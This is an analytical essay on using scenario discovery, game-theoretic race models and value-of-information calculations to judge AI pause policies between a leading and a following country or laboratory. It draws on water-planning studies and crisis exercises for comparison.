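Analysts might sample a wider range for the lag, since Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023. Rival intent is missing from the table because the follower always runs at full speed in the simulations. Analysts could represent rival intent with two more inputs: how hard the follower works on its own research, and how much it adopts from the leader. With twelve inputs, 1,800 runs would score 1.9 on the rule of thumb for sample size, which is within the recommended range. The model runs in a web browser, so many more runs should be feasible.

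Analysts shouldn't sample the lag and the catch-up time independently, because some pairs are impossible. They could instead sample the lag and the follower's reliance on diffusion, calculate the catch-up time from those, and give it to PRIM as an input. They should also be careful about varying takeoff length independently of catch-up time. Doubling takeoff length to 36 months moves the end of cooperation only from month 18.9 to 19.1, but that check holds the initial catch-up time at 12 months. If a faster takeoff also helped the follower catch up sooner, its effect could be much larger.

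The productivity of safety research should also be varied over a wide range. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch up. At the fitted productivity, the leader needs at least 17.2 months of pure safety research before its final model can meet the limit. It has 30 months, including the maximum delay, so the regulator cannot keep both promises if productivity is below 57% of the fitted value. By the same arithmetic, that minimum would rise to 72% if the rival could catch up in six months.

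Even two inputs can show why a joint search is useful. This table gives the month until which cooperation holds in a 36-month pause:

| Cost of monitoring | No delay before restart | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

Suppose a pause fails if cooperation breaks down while a secret advance could still succeed before the scheduled restart. A 36-month pause is vulnerable to this until month 31.8, so it fails in eight of the nine cases. A 24-month pause is vulnerable only until about month 16.5, and it fails in five. A one-month delay makes the shorter pause fail at the baseline cost but not at half that cost. An analyst who changed only the delay would miss that its effect depends on the cost.

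The definition of success is again open to dispute. The agreement game treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in the baseline, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still completes takeoff first, at month 39.6. A government that cared only about who finishes first would not count that run as a failure.

### Models that derive the rival's choice

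In other models, the rival's behavior follows from its incentives. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a share of the firms' top speed, and there is no danger while capability is at or below the level safety has reached. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β.

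The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a safe pace together.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace. The upper one is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races.

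In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0 and the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader with a small head start slows to the safe pace and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then keeps to that pace too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival always races, the leader does better by racing at once, which gets it 0.3448, than by slowing down temporarily, which gets it 0.3396. The physical inputs are identical in both cases, so PRIM could not separate these runs unless analysts recorded the rival's strategy as an input.

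Pacing is harder to sustain when secrecy delays each firm's view of its rival's progress, because a firm can build a lead before the other responds. If the hazard is high enough, though, firms can sustain pacing despite any delay.

A related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats intent partly as a fixed trait by allowing for a rival that never stops, whatever the danger. It defines trust as the belief that the rival is not of this kind. With low trust, firms race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Analysts could sample trust directly, which makes it a convenient input for scenario discovery.

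Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same takeoff model to three competing laboratories. Each chooses how much compute to spend on capability research, knowing that an earlier arrival improves its chance of a commercial prize but adds to a danger that all three share. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that cuts total hazard by at least

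*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With *N* = 3 laboratories, a monthly discount rate *r* of 0.25%, a sensitivity κ of 7.5% to each month's head start, and a prize worth half the industry's value (π = 0.5), this comes to about 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule binding all three, the delay would be worth accepting for 0.25 points. Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories spend 50% of their compute on capability research, so the model derives their response to restraint but not their initial speed.

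If one laboratory cuts its share to 0.06%, the others slow only to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. In response to small changes, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times the rest of a laboratory's value and speed up if it is less.

Takeoff length also affects how laboratories behave. With κ unchanged, they devote 33% of their compute to capability research in a 36-month takeoff and 95%, the maximum, in a 12-month one. Analysts who sampled takeoff length and rival intent independently would therefore include many runs with a fast takeoff and a relaxed rival, a combination this model makes unlikely.

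The simplest alternative is a game in which two states each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use four inputs: the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and technological uncertainty. They measure this harm relative to the value of winning safely, and assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

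Roussel and colleagues' formulas can be applied to a contest in which the winner gains everything, uncertainty is low (0.1) and the states are level. A mutual pause is then stable once the cost exceeds 1.6, but a mutual race is also stable until the cost reaches 8.9. They call the range where both are stable a world of trust, because each state will pause only if it expects the other to.

If one state has a lead of 0.2 and the cost is 3, the leader prefers to pause even if the follower races, and the follower prefers to race even if the leader pauses. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%. The follower would join the pause only if the cost exceeded 3.6. With no lead, both could have paused at the same cost.

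### The same policy in different models

The models give different results when the leader holds back alone:

| Model | Takeoff length | Rival intent | Result of holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, two countries | Input | Fixed at full speed in the simulations, derived from payoffs in the agreement game | The follower overtakes if the pause lasts more than 12 months |
| Gan, three laboratories | Input | Derived from payoffs | Rivals slow a little, and most of the risk remains |
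| Fudenberg and Koh, changing speeds | None | Derived from payoffs, sometimes with two possible outcomes | Pays if the rival paces after catching up, but may not if it always races |
| Roussel and colleagues | None | Derived from payoffs | The leader may pause while the follower races |

The models also have different conditions for failure. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues, greater danger favours restraint because it gives each side more reason to avoid a race. In Gan's agreement game, too much danger can make cooperation fail, because the leader no longer dares to restart and so can't deter cheating. A longer lead gives Gan's leader more time to respond, but in the moratorium model it can tempt the follower to race.

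For a first study, analysts could use Gan's two-country model, the only one that combines a catch-up time in months, a takeoff length and a pause by the leader. They could run it with several types of follower: one that always races, one that matches the leader's restraint, and one that responds as the three laboratories do. Computing the moratorium formulas as well would take almost no extra time and would show whether the follower has any reason to behave in each of these ways.

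## How far can a vulnerability map be trusted?

A map made with Gan's two-country model would depend on how far the analysts let each input range, what they count as failure and how they assume the follower behaves. Researchers in water planning have measured the effect of several of these choices, and analysts can correct for most of them with little effort. The follower's behaviour is the hardest problem because the follower can see the policy and respond to it, which is enough to reverse the advice in the pause example.

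### Ranges and sampling

Analysts usually spread their runs evenly over the range of each input and consider this neutral because it favours no forecast. Julianne Quinn and colleagues questioned this in a 2020 study of drought in the Upper Colorado River Basin that modelled hundreds of water-rights holders. According to Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, they used four sampling designs, some centred on the past century's conditions and others based on climate projections or reconstructions of the distant past. The designs gave very different answers about who would run short of water and which factors planners should monitor. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, concludes that there is no strictly neutral way to sample and that analysts should try several designs.

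*Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* (2023) mentions a similar test by Reis and Shortridge, who repeated an analysis of a reservoir system in Ethiopia with four distributions for the uncertain inputs. Wider ranges made the plans look less robust, and the choice of distribution could also change the vulnerabilities that scenario discovery found.

As the pause example showed, a wider range for catch-up time changes a box's coverage but not its density. The ranking of inputs also depends on the ranges. If takeoff length ranged from 6 to 18 months instead of 6 to 36, the share of failing runs with too short a takeoff would rise from half to 80%, and a minister would hear that takeoff length matters more than the rival. But the pause would still fail whenever the takeoff was under 12 months. The 12-month threshold comes from the model rather than the chosen ranges, so it deserves more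 trust than the ranking.

Analysts can still miss an edge that lies outside the range they sampled. If they assumed that no takeoff could be shorter than a year, they would never find the second box. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* describes a 2025 experiment in which people assigned extreme values to sets of driving forces under one of three wordings. Asking for "plausible" values drew about the same answers as asking for "probable" ones, while asking for "surprising" values drew more extreme answers. To avoid ranges that are too narrow, analysts should probably ask experts which values would surprise them.

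Analysts can estimate what a different distribution would have produced without running the model again, by weighting each existing run according to how much more or less often the new distribution would have drawn it. For example, if they think high effort by the follower is more likely than low effort, they can weight each run in proportion to that effort. The density of the box with *C* below 4 and *r* above 1/3 then rises from 90% to 93%, and its coverage from 50% to 59%. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* proposes a framework for checking how robustness changes under a large number of such distributions. If the main conclusions hold under these distributions, they depend little on the choice to sample evenly.

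### Different failure thresholds

Analysts also have to decide what counts as failure, and people with different interests will disagree. In *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests*, Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues tried 100 failure thresholds for each water user in the same Colorado basin. Each threshold specified a size of shortage and how often the user would tolerate it. The team simulated 1,000 combinations of 14 uncertain factors, using ten 105-year streamflow histories for each combination.

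For one farmer with a water right of middling seniority, two of the thresholds gave these results:

| Tolerable shortage | Runs that meet the threshold | Most important factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of demand, up to 80% of the time | 16% | Timing of snowmelt |
| 80% of demand, up to 20% of the time | 52% | Average flow in dry years |

The threshold also changed who looked vulnerable. A farmer with a senior right was more robust than one with a junior right under the first of these thresholds, but less robust when the threshold was a 30% shortage for 30% of the time.

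The six-month pause shows the same effect. Each row has the same requirement for safety work, but the leader may need only to stay ahead, or to have a lead of three or six months when the pause ends.

| Lead required at the end | Runs that fail | Catch-up times at which the follower's effort can decide whether the leader keeps the required lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0 to 6 months |
| 3 months | 60% | 3 to 9 months |
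| 6 months | 80% | 6 to 12 months |

Requiring a larger lead produces more failures and changes which followers are dangerous. Modelling cannot determine how large a lead a government needs.

Analysts usually deal with this by publishing several maps, one for each threshold of failure. This takes almost no extra work, because they can reuse the same runs and only reclassify which ones count as failures. But a minister can't use a hundred maps, so analysts should pick two or three thresholds that people in the dispute actually hold. Hadjimichael and colleagues chose theirs partly from the shortages that users had experienced. Nobody has experienced a pause in AI, so the thresholds for one would have to come from interviews or argument.

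### Inputs that move together

Latin hypercube sampling normally treats inputs as independent. Hadjimichael and colleagues sampled theirs this way, though they acknowledge that the real factors are probably correlated. In about 6% of their combinations, the average "dry" year was wetter than the average "wet" one, so they had to swap the labels before classifying the runs. They defend independent sampling as a way to screen for combinations that matter before asking how likely those combinations are.

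In AI competition, takeoff length and catch-up time may be related, but the direction isn't obvious. AI that speeds up engineering could help a follower close the gap sooner, so short takeoffs would go with short catch-up times. But a leader in a fast takeoff could also gain so much capability before it stops that the follower needs longer to catch up.

The pause example shows roughly how much this could matter if we keep the same ranges but link the two inputs completely, first so that they rise together and then so that one rises as the other falls.

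| Relation between takeoff length and catch-up time | Runs that fail | Runs that would fail if the follower could never overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Rise together | 29% | 20% |
| Independent | 40% | 20% |
| One rises as the other falls | 45% | 20% |

The conditions for failure are the same in all three rows, but the two kinds of failure coincide in 16% of runs in the first row, 5% in the second and none in the third. This overlap affects what a government should do. Export controls that stopped any follower from overtaking would prevent failure in 25% of runs in the third row but only 9% in the first, where many of the pauses they protected would still fail because the takeoff is too short.

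Analysts could run all three versions, since real correlations are likely to lie between the extremes. Where they understand what causes a correlation, it is better to include that cause in the model. Hadjimichael and colleagues did this by making irrigation demand rise in years with low streamflow. For AI, analysts could make the follower's research speed depend on its current capability, as Gan does.

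### What the model leaves out

A box describes which inputs go with failure in one model. It doesn't show what would happen if a government changed one of those inputs in a particular way. For example, two followers can have the same catch-up time even though one mostly copies the leader and the other does its own research. Better security would slow the first but hardly affect the second.

A map also omits whatever its model omits. Reed warns that analysts often tacitly assume their model is credible. Shortridge (2016), in *Robust Water Resources Management Under Climatic and Environmental Uncertainty*, notes that the best choice of infrastructure can vary greatly with the climate model, and that in some regions some models project more rainfall and others less. A model with too little detail can also hide differences in vulnerability. In the Colorado study, some farmers with senior water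 rights on small tributaries could be more vulnerable than farmers with junior rights on the main river. A model that treated agriculture as a single user would have hidden this. Similarly, a model that treats a country as a single AI developer could hide differences between its laboratories.

Comparing maps from models with different structures is the best check available. For the pause with a required three-month lead, one such comparison is between the simple model and the 60-step example in which the follower also learns from the leader. This comparison keeps that example's learning and research rates and varies only the initial gap.

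| Follower's own research | Pause fails in the simple model if catch-up time is below | Pause fails with learning from the leader if catch-up time is below |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9 months | 9 months |
| None | 3 months | 5.5 months |

The two models give the same result for a follower at full speed but different results for one that does no research. A minister could therefore rely more confidently on the result for the first case. For the second case, the analysts would need to find out how much a follower can learn from a leader that has stopped.

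Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they all omit the same thing. In the pause model and Gan's agreement game, neither country can attack the other's data centres or steal a finished AI model. If such moves are likely, the two models could give the same wrong result.

### A rival that responds to the policy

A rival can study a policy and look for its weak point, whereas rainfall doesn't depend on where engineers build a reservoir. Insurers faced the same problem with terrorists after the attacks of September 2001. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, Gordon Woo argued in 2002 that the probabilistic methods used for natural catastrophes were "simply not up to the challenge". Woo, who built an early terrorism model for the firm Risk Management Solutions, used game theory instead.

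Whether a threat comes from chance or from an adversary affects the choice of policy. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) work out in *Nature plays with dice* how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. The defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most effect if the threat is chance, but should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if an adversary will choose which to attack.

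Analysts have three main ways to represent a rival's intent:

- They can sample it, as they would rainfall. The pause example does this by drawing the follower's effort evenly between zero and full speed.
- They can derive it from payoffs, by writing down what the follower gains from each choice and assuming that it picks the best one.
- They can search for the worst response. For each combination of the other inputs, an algorithm tries many courses of action for the follower and keeps the one that does most damage to the policy.

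Suppose the follower knows its catch-up time. If its payoffs favour mutual restraint, it matches the pause. If they favour winning, it races at full speed whenever it can overtake, which is also the worst response from the leader's point of view. The results for pauses of different lengths are:

| Length of pause | Fails with sampled effort | Fails if the follower prefers restraint | Fails if the follower prefers winning |
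|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 30% | 48% |
| 6 months | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 9 months | 44% | 10% | 78% |

A nine-month pause is the best of the three pause lengths against a follower that prefers restraint and by far the worst against one that prefers winning. Sampling effort averages these two cases, so the length of the pause hardly seems to matter. It gives the same failure rates as assuming that a follower able to overtake would do so half the time. This is a strong assumption about a rival's politics, and nobody chose it deliberately.

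Deriving intent from payoffs, which looks more principled, requires analysts to know the payoffs. In Gan's game, modest changes to the payoffs moved the end of cooperation by many months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same payoffs can support either racing or restraint, so the derived response could be wrong even if analysts got every payoff right.

Searching for the worst response avoids guessing at the rival's motives and shows where the policy is safe whatever the rival does. In the six-month example, the pause succeeds whatever the follower does in 40% of runs, those with a catch-up time above six months and a takeoff above twelve. It fails whatever the follower does in another 20%, and in the remaining 40% the outcome depends on the follower's choice. The method is pessimistic, because the worst response may require the follower to know exactly how far behind it is, or to take a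 risk of catastrophe to itself that it would never accept. A government that planned only for the worst response might never agree to any restraint.

An adaptive policy needs this search most, because a rival can learn the rule. Suppose the leader will end a six-month pause if it sees the follower working at more than a third of full speed. A follower that wants to win will stay just below that level. It then gains two months instead of six and overtakes in 17% of runs, compared with 50% when the leader has no such rule. This improvement assumes that the leader can measure effort accurately. A follower that hides its work could still gain the full six months. Random sampling would include few followers that stay just under the limit, and none that hide their work unless the analysts had included hiding as an input.

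Analysts should make separate maps for a follower that matches restraint, one that does what its payoffs favour, and one that picks the worst response. If a policy does acceptably on all three, the government doesn't have to decide which kind of follower it faces.

### Whether to leave out probabilities

Analysts using scenario discovery find the conditions under which a policy fails before they ask how likely those conditions are. Critics think this order is a mistake, or at least that analysts can't really follow it.

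The first reason to wait is that experts disagree. *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis* describes how studies that asked experts about the future costs of energy technologies produced conflicting probability distributions, and therefore conflicting advice on research funding. A group that must agree on a distribution before comparing policies may never compare them. Andrew Parker, a behavioural scientist at RAND, adds in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023) that people can reject a single forecast more easily than a set of possibilities, and may find possibilities less threatening. For example, an American official might refuse to consider a Chinese lead as a prediction but be willing to plan for it as a possibility.

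The critics' best argument is that nobody can choose a policy without some view of what is likely. Suppose an adviser gives a 30% chance to a takeoff under 9 months and a 60% chance to one under 15 months. If the rest of the pause example stays the same, including how effort is sampled, the three-month pause fails 65% of the time and the nine-month pause 56%. This adviser should prefer the longer pause, even though it fails in more of the runs when they are sampled evenly and counted without weights.

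Sampling evenly also uses a distribution, and many readers will mistake the share of failing runs for a probability. Parker warns that scenarios can create a false sense of equal likelihood, and that vivid details make an unlikely future feel more probable. Adding a third condition to a box can never make it more likely, but may make it sound more convincing.

One compromise is to identify the critical regions for a policy first and then estimate their probability. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making* reports that Shortridge and Zaitchik did this using climate projections. Taner and colleagues did something similar with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. AI analysts have no equivalent of climate projections, so they would have to rely on experts, who would only need to judge the probability of each box, as in the break-even calculation for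 the pause.

Finding the boxes first and then asking how likely they are seems the right order for AI competition, provided that analysts eventually do the second. This order answers the complaint that choosing a policy requires probabilities. But the map still depends on probabilities, because the sampling distribution affects which boxes the algorithm finds. Analysts should therefore check the boxes under several distributions before asking anyone how likely they are.

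### Do people make better decisions with scenarios?

An accurate map could still help no one. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the best experiment on this. Participants had to recommend a fishery management policy that balanced economic and environmental goals under great uncertainty. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two versions of a computer dashboard, which showed the future either as scenarios or as forecasts.

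The fishery had 79 possible combinations of policies. According to Maven's Notebook, participants could explore 18 with fairly high expected value, including five that the researchers had designed to perform well over a wide range of futures. Someone choosing among the 18 at random would pick one of those five 28% of the time.

Both groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding policies with a high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to say they had imagined a single future and planned for it. They were also the only ones who had seen actual likelihoods, which didn't appear to help them.

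This result is encouraging, but it concerns which options people chose. The project was also meant to test whether scenarios help people invent better options. Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* describes a plan to leave the most successful adaptive strategy out of the initial options and see who would discover it. Inventing a new policy, such as a pause that ends at a signpost, may be more useful to a government than choosing well from a list.

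Focusing on worst cases could also mislead officials who see a map for only one policy. A pause does worst when a rival overtakes the party that paused, while the worst futures for continuing include a catastrophe. Officials who see only the pause's failures would probably become more reluctant to pause, whatever the risks of continuing, so analysts should show both maps side by side.

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested the products of scenario discovery more directly. In two experiments, users preferred the simpler and more accurate scenarios that came from rotating the inputs, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. Combining catch-up time with the months a follower gains would meet that condition, but combining catch-up time with the cost of monitoring would not. Experts interviewed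 by the team found scenarios written by people easier to understand and more useful for setting a study's scope. They thought the computer-derived scenarios held more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs and making choices. These preferences and opinions are weaker evidence than differences in people's decisions would be.

There is little evidence on how scenarios affect professionals' judgement. Phadnis et al. (2017) found only three earlier experiments on scenario planning and managers' judgement, all with students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions. In their own three field studies with experts, scenarios had no consistent effect on confidence but made flexible options more attractive. In AI policy, a flexible option might be a pause that the leader can end early. Nobody in these studies was facing an adversary, so the results can't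 show whether officials would use a vulnerability map well during a race.

### Written scenarios and crisis exercises

Scenario writers and exercise players can notice possibilities that modellers never included. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it succeeds, while repeatedly asking what happens next and whether each actor is following its incentives. When the group tried this with a US–Chinese pause, it realised a robust agreement would need verification technology that largely didn't exist, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop it. A model with a fixed cost of monitoring would not have revealed this problem, because it assumes that monitoring is already possible.

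The group also admits that a story follows one path, doesn't show which details matter to the outcome, and can make its writer too confident in that path. For example, a story could show that a pause fails against a fast follower, but not whether "fast" means catching up in three months or nine.

Unlike models, exercises involve people who make their own choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies racing towards powerful AI. An independent specialist interviewed the three lead facilitators about what they had seen between 2020 and 2024. Teams very commonly stole model weights or technical secrets. They often deceived each other even when they had agreed to slow down, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the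 winner from deploying its AI. Modellers could add all three moves to their models, but how often players chose them is poor evidence of how often governments would.

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises concentrate on decisions in a crisis. Girven, writing for the programme, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that begins with China launching a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then claims to have already reached it and asks for government help.

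Participants who believed the first country to arrive would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Participants also had to judge whether the technical claims were true. A model run starts from a known catch-up time, so it can't show what officials do when they don't trust that estimate.

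The six runs all began with the same crisis and varied only the people. Simulations usually vary the world thousands of times while the actors follow fixed rules, so simulations are much better at finding thresholds and combinations of conditions. *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems confronting change* (2025) notes that a few scenarios chosen in advance can miss extremes and effects on particular groups, but it also criticises the usual summaries of model runs for losing the dynamics that led to each result.

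Modelling and exercises can be used to correct each other. An exercise could start from conditions where the modelled outcome depends on the follower's choices, such as a catch-up time of four months and a takeoff of 18 months. Under those conditions, a six-month pause fails only if the follower works at more than two thirds of full speed, and a team playing the follower would have to decide whether to work that fast. The team's reasons could suggest new rules for the model, but they would be weak evidence of how Beijing would decide. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly between playing presidents of different US parties.

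## How could a vulnerability map show which intelligence is worth gathering?

The map for the six-month pause involves catch-up time, the follower's effort and takeoff length. A government could try to find out about any of these before it commits to a pause. Intelligence agencies have limited resources, so the government needs some way to decide which to pursue, and a factor's presence on the map is not enough reason to choose it.

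Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* set out the usual test for whether information is worth gathering. A fact is worth learning only if it could change the choice. The value of information is how much better the decision turns out, on average, when the fact is learned first. Howard's example was a construction company bidding for a contract that would go to the lowest bidder. He asked how much the company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest competing bid.

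Suppose the work would cost the company 100, and the lowest competing bid is equally likely to be 120 or 160. A bid just under 120 always wins and earns about 20. A bid just under 160 earns about 60 but wins only half the time, so it earns about 30 on average. Without a spy, the company does better with the higher bid. With the spy's report, it earns about 20 or 60, depending on the competing bid, for an average of 40. The report is therefore worth about 10, the difference between 40 and 30. If the work cost 170, the company would not bid in either case, and the report would be worth nothing.

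The 10 is both the improvement in the average result and the most the company should pay. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes these two measures because they can differ for someone who dislikes risk.

By the same test, analysts need to compare the map of the pause with maps of the alternatives to see what is worth learning. The pause map alone shows that a close follower is bad for a pause, but not whether the government could do anything better.

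### Comparing two maps

Suppose the only alternative to the six-month pause is to carry on without pausing. Because the leader never stops, the follower doesn't overtake. But researchers need 18 months for safety work and have only the *T* months of the takeoff to do it. Carrying on therefore fails whenever *T* is below 18, which happens in 40% of runs. The six-month pause also fails in 40% of runs, the ones in which the follower overtakes or *T* is below 12.

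The two policies fail equally often, but not always in the same runs. Analysts can see this by testing both on the same 1,800 combinations of inputs.

| Takeoff length | Would the follower overtake during a pause? | Six-month pause | Carrying on | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | Either | Fails | Fails | 360 |
| 12 to 18 months | Yes | Fails | Fails | 90 |
| 12 to 18 months | No | Succeeds | Fails | 270 |
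| Over 18 months | Yes | Fails | Succeeds | 270 |
| Over 18 months | No | Succeeds | Succeeds | 810 |

The choice of policy makes a difference in only 540 runs. Half of the pause's 720 failures have a takeoff under 12 months, which defeats both policies, and both policies also fail in another 90. Intelligence can't help in those 450 runs because the government has no good option to switch to and needs a new policy.

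Analysts can also use PRIM to look for runs in which only the pause fails. The box with *C* below 4, *r* above 1/3 and *T* above 18 contains 240 runs, and in 210 of them the pause fails but carrying on would have worked. The original box had no limit on takeoff length, but this one needs a minimum because carrying on works only if the takeoff is long enough.

### What each fact is worth

For now, we treat the share of runs as a probability. With no information, the government fails 40% of the time whichever policy it picks.

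Suppose it learns the takeoff length, *T*. If *T* is under 12 months, which happens 20% of the time, it fails anyway. If *T* is between 12 and 18 months, which also happens 20% of the time, it should pause. It then fails only in the quarter of cases in which the follower overtakes, which adds 5 percentage points. If *T* is above 18 months, it should carry on, and it never fails. Its total chance of failure is 25%.

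Learning catch-up time takes a little more work. Let *q* be the chance that the follower overtakes during the pause. The pause fails with probability

0.2 + 0.8*q*,

and carrying on fails with probability 0.4, so the pause is better when *q* is below 0.25. For a catch-up time *C* under six months, the follower overtakes if its effort is above *C*/6, so *q* = 1 − *C*/6. This is below 0.25 when *C* is above 4.5 months.

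The government should therefore carry on if *C* is below 4.5, which is 37.5% of the time, and it then fails in 40% of cases. It should pause in the other 62.5%. Only 2.5% of those followers overtake, so the pause fails 22% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.375 × 0.40 + 0.625 × 0.22 = 28.75%.

If the government learns only the follower's effort *r*, the chance of being overtaken is *r*/2, and the pause is better when *r* is below one half. The pause fails 30% of the time in that half of cases, and carrying on fails 40% of the time in the other half, so the average failure rate is 35%.

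If the government learns both *C* and *r*, it knows whether the follower would overtake. If the follower would (25% of the time), the government carries on and fails in 40% of cases. Otherwise, it pauses and fails in 20% of cases. Its overall failure rate is 25%.

| What the government learns | Failure rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | None |
| Follower's effort | 35% | 5 points |
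| Catch-up time | 28.75% | 11.25 points |
| Catch-up time and effort | 25% | 15 points |
| Takeoff length | 25% | 15 points |
| All three | 25% | 15 points |

Knowing takeoff length and knowing the rival are substitutes in this example. If the government learns that takeoff will last 15 months, it knows that carrying on will fail, so it should pause whatever the follower is like. If it learns instead that the follower would not overtake, it knows that a pause can only help, so it should pause whatever the takeoff length. An agency that added up the separate values of the three facts would get 31.25 points, more than twice the most anyone can gain. It would do better to find out which of the substitutes is easier to learn, if either can be learned at all.

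The substitution is exact only because all failures count equally. Suppose instead that a government counts too little safety work as a loss of 1 and being overtaken as a loss of 2, whether or not its safety work also falls short. Carrying on then has an average loss of 0.40, and the pause 0.65. Learning takeoff length lowers the average loss to 0.30, learning catch-up time lowers it to 0.29, and learning both catch-up time and effort lowers it to 0.25. This government should find out about the rival if it can, because even with a takeoff of 15 months, a pause carries a one-in-four chance of being overtaken.

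Adding a policy option can also make the same facts more valuable to learn. A 12-month pause always leaves enough time for safety work, but the follower overtakes in half of all runs, so it is a poor choice without information. If it is added to the other two options and failures again count equally, learning takeoff length cuts the failure rate to 15%, compared with 25% when only the other two are available. Learning catch-up time and effort does the same.

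### A precedent from the Cold War

*A Value for Information*, a Cold War article by Oldham that the CIA released in 1996, proposed ranking intelligence on Soviet forces in a similar way. Analysts would simulate a nuclear war in which the American planner assigned weapons using an estimate that was wrong by a chosen amount, such as 40% too many or too few Soviet missiles. They would then rerun the war with a smaller error and see how much less damage the United States suffered. Doing this for each kind of fact would show where better estimates helped most.

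How precisely it was worth locating Soviet missile sites depended on what the planner could do with the information. With the forces expected in 1970, reducing the average error below about 1,500 feet was worth nothing, whichever side struck first. Oldham then assumed much less powerful but more accurate American weapons and much stronger Soviet sites. Under those extreme conditions, reducing the error was worthwhile down to about 300 feet.

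To compare the value of intelligence with its cost, Oldham also proposed finding how much extra military force would give the same improvement and using the price of that force as the value of the information.

In the pause example, the value of intelligence can similarly be expressed in months of lead instead of weapons. If every follower were *d* months further behind, it would overtake the leader during the pause with probability (6 − *d*)²/144. About two extra months of lead would make the pause fail as rarely as knowing catch-up time does, and three would match knowing takeoff length. A government could compare those figures with what it would take to gain two or three months by other means, such as export controls.

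### Asking a yes-or-no question

To get the full 11.25 points, the government only needs to know whether catch-up time exceeds 4.5 months, because the better policy is the same for every value on the same side of that threshold. Similarly, for takeoff length, it only needs to know whether *T* exceeds 18 months. If it doesn't, the government can pause, since carrying on is certain to fail.

Questions of this kind should often be enough in larger models too. *Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2015), a paper on medical spending decisions, observes that the best choice rarely changes more than once or twice as one input varies over its range. The best policy may change more often in AI competition, but analysts can check by plotting each policy's failure rate against the input and seeing where the lines cross.

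Intelligence is also useful when it is sometimes wrong. Suppose an agency answers the 4.5-month question correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The government follows the answer, with these results:

| True catch-up time | Share of cases | Failure rate after a right answer | Failure rate after a wrong answer | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.5 months | 62.5% | 22% | 40% | 25.6% |
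| Below 4.5 months | 37.5% | 40% | 70% | 46% |

The overall failure rate is 0.625 × 25.6% + 0.375 × 46%, or 33.25%. The answer is still worth 6.75 points, 60% as much as a perfect one. An answer that was right half the time would be worth nothing, and each ten-point gain in reliability above that adds 2.25 points.

Real errors would probably do less harm than this. An agency is most likely to be wrong when the true catch-up time is close to 4.5 months, where the two policies fail about equally often. If all the mistakes were within 1.2 months of that point, the agency would still be wrong 20% of the time, but the failure rate would be 30.35%. Working hard to settle the closest cases is therefore a poor use of resources, like locating a missile site to within 1,000 feet when 1,500 will do.

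### Without agreed probabilities

The calculations so far rely on treating an even spread of runs as a forecast, which it isn't, but most of the reasoning holds without that assumption. To choose between the two policies, advisers need only judge whether it is more likely that only the pause would fail or that only carrying on would. They don't need probabilities for the runs in which both policies succeed or both fail.

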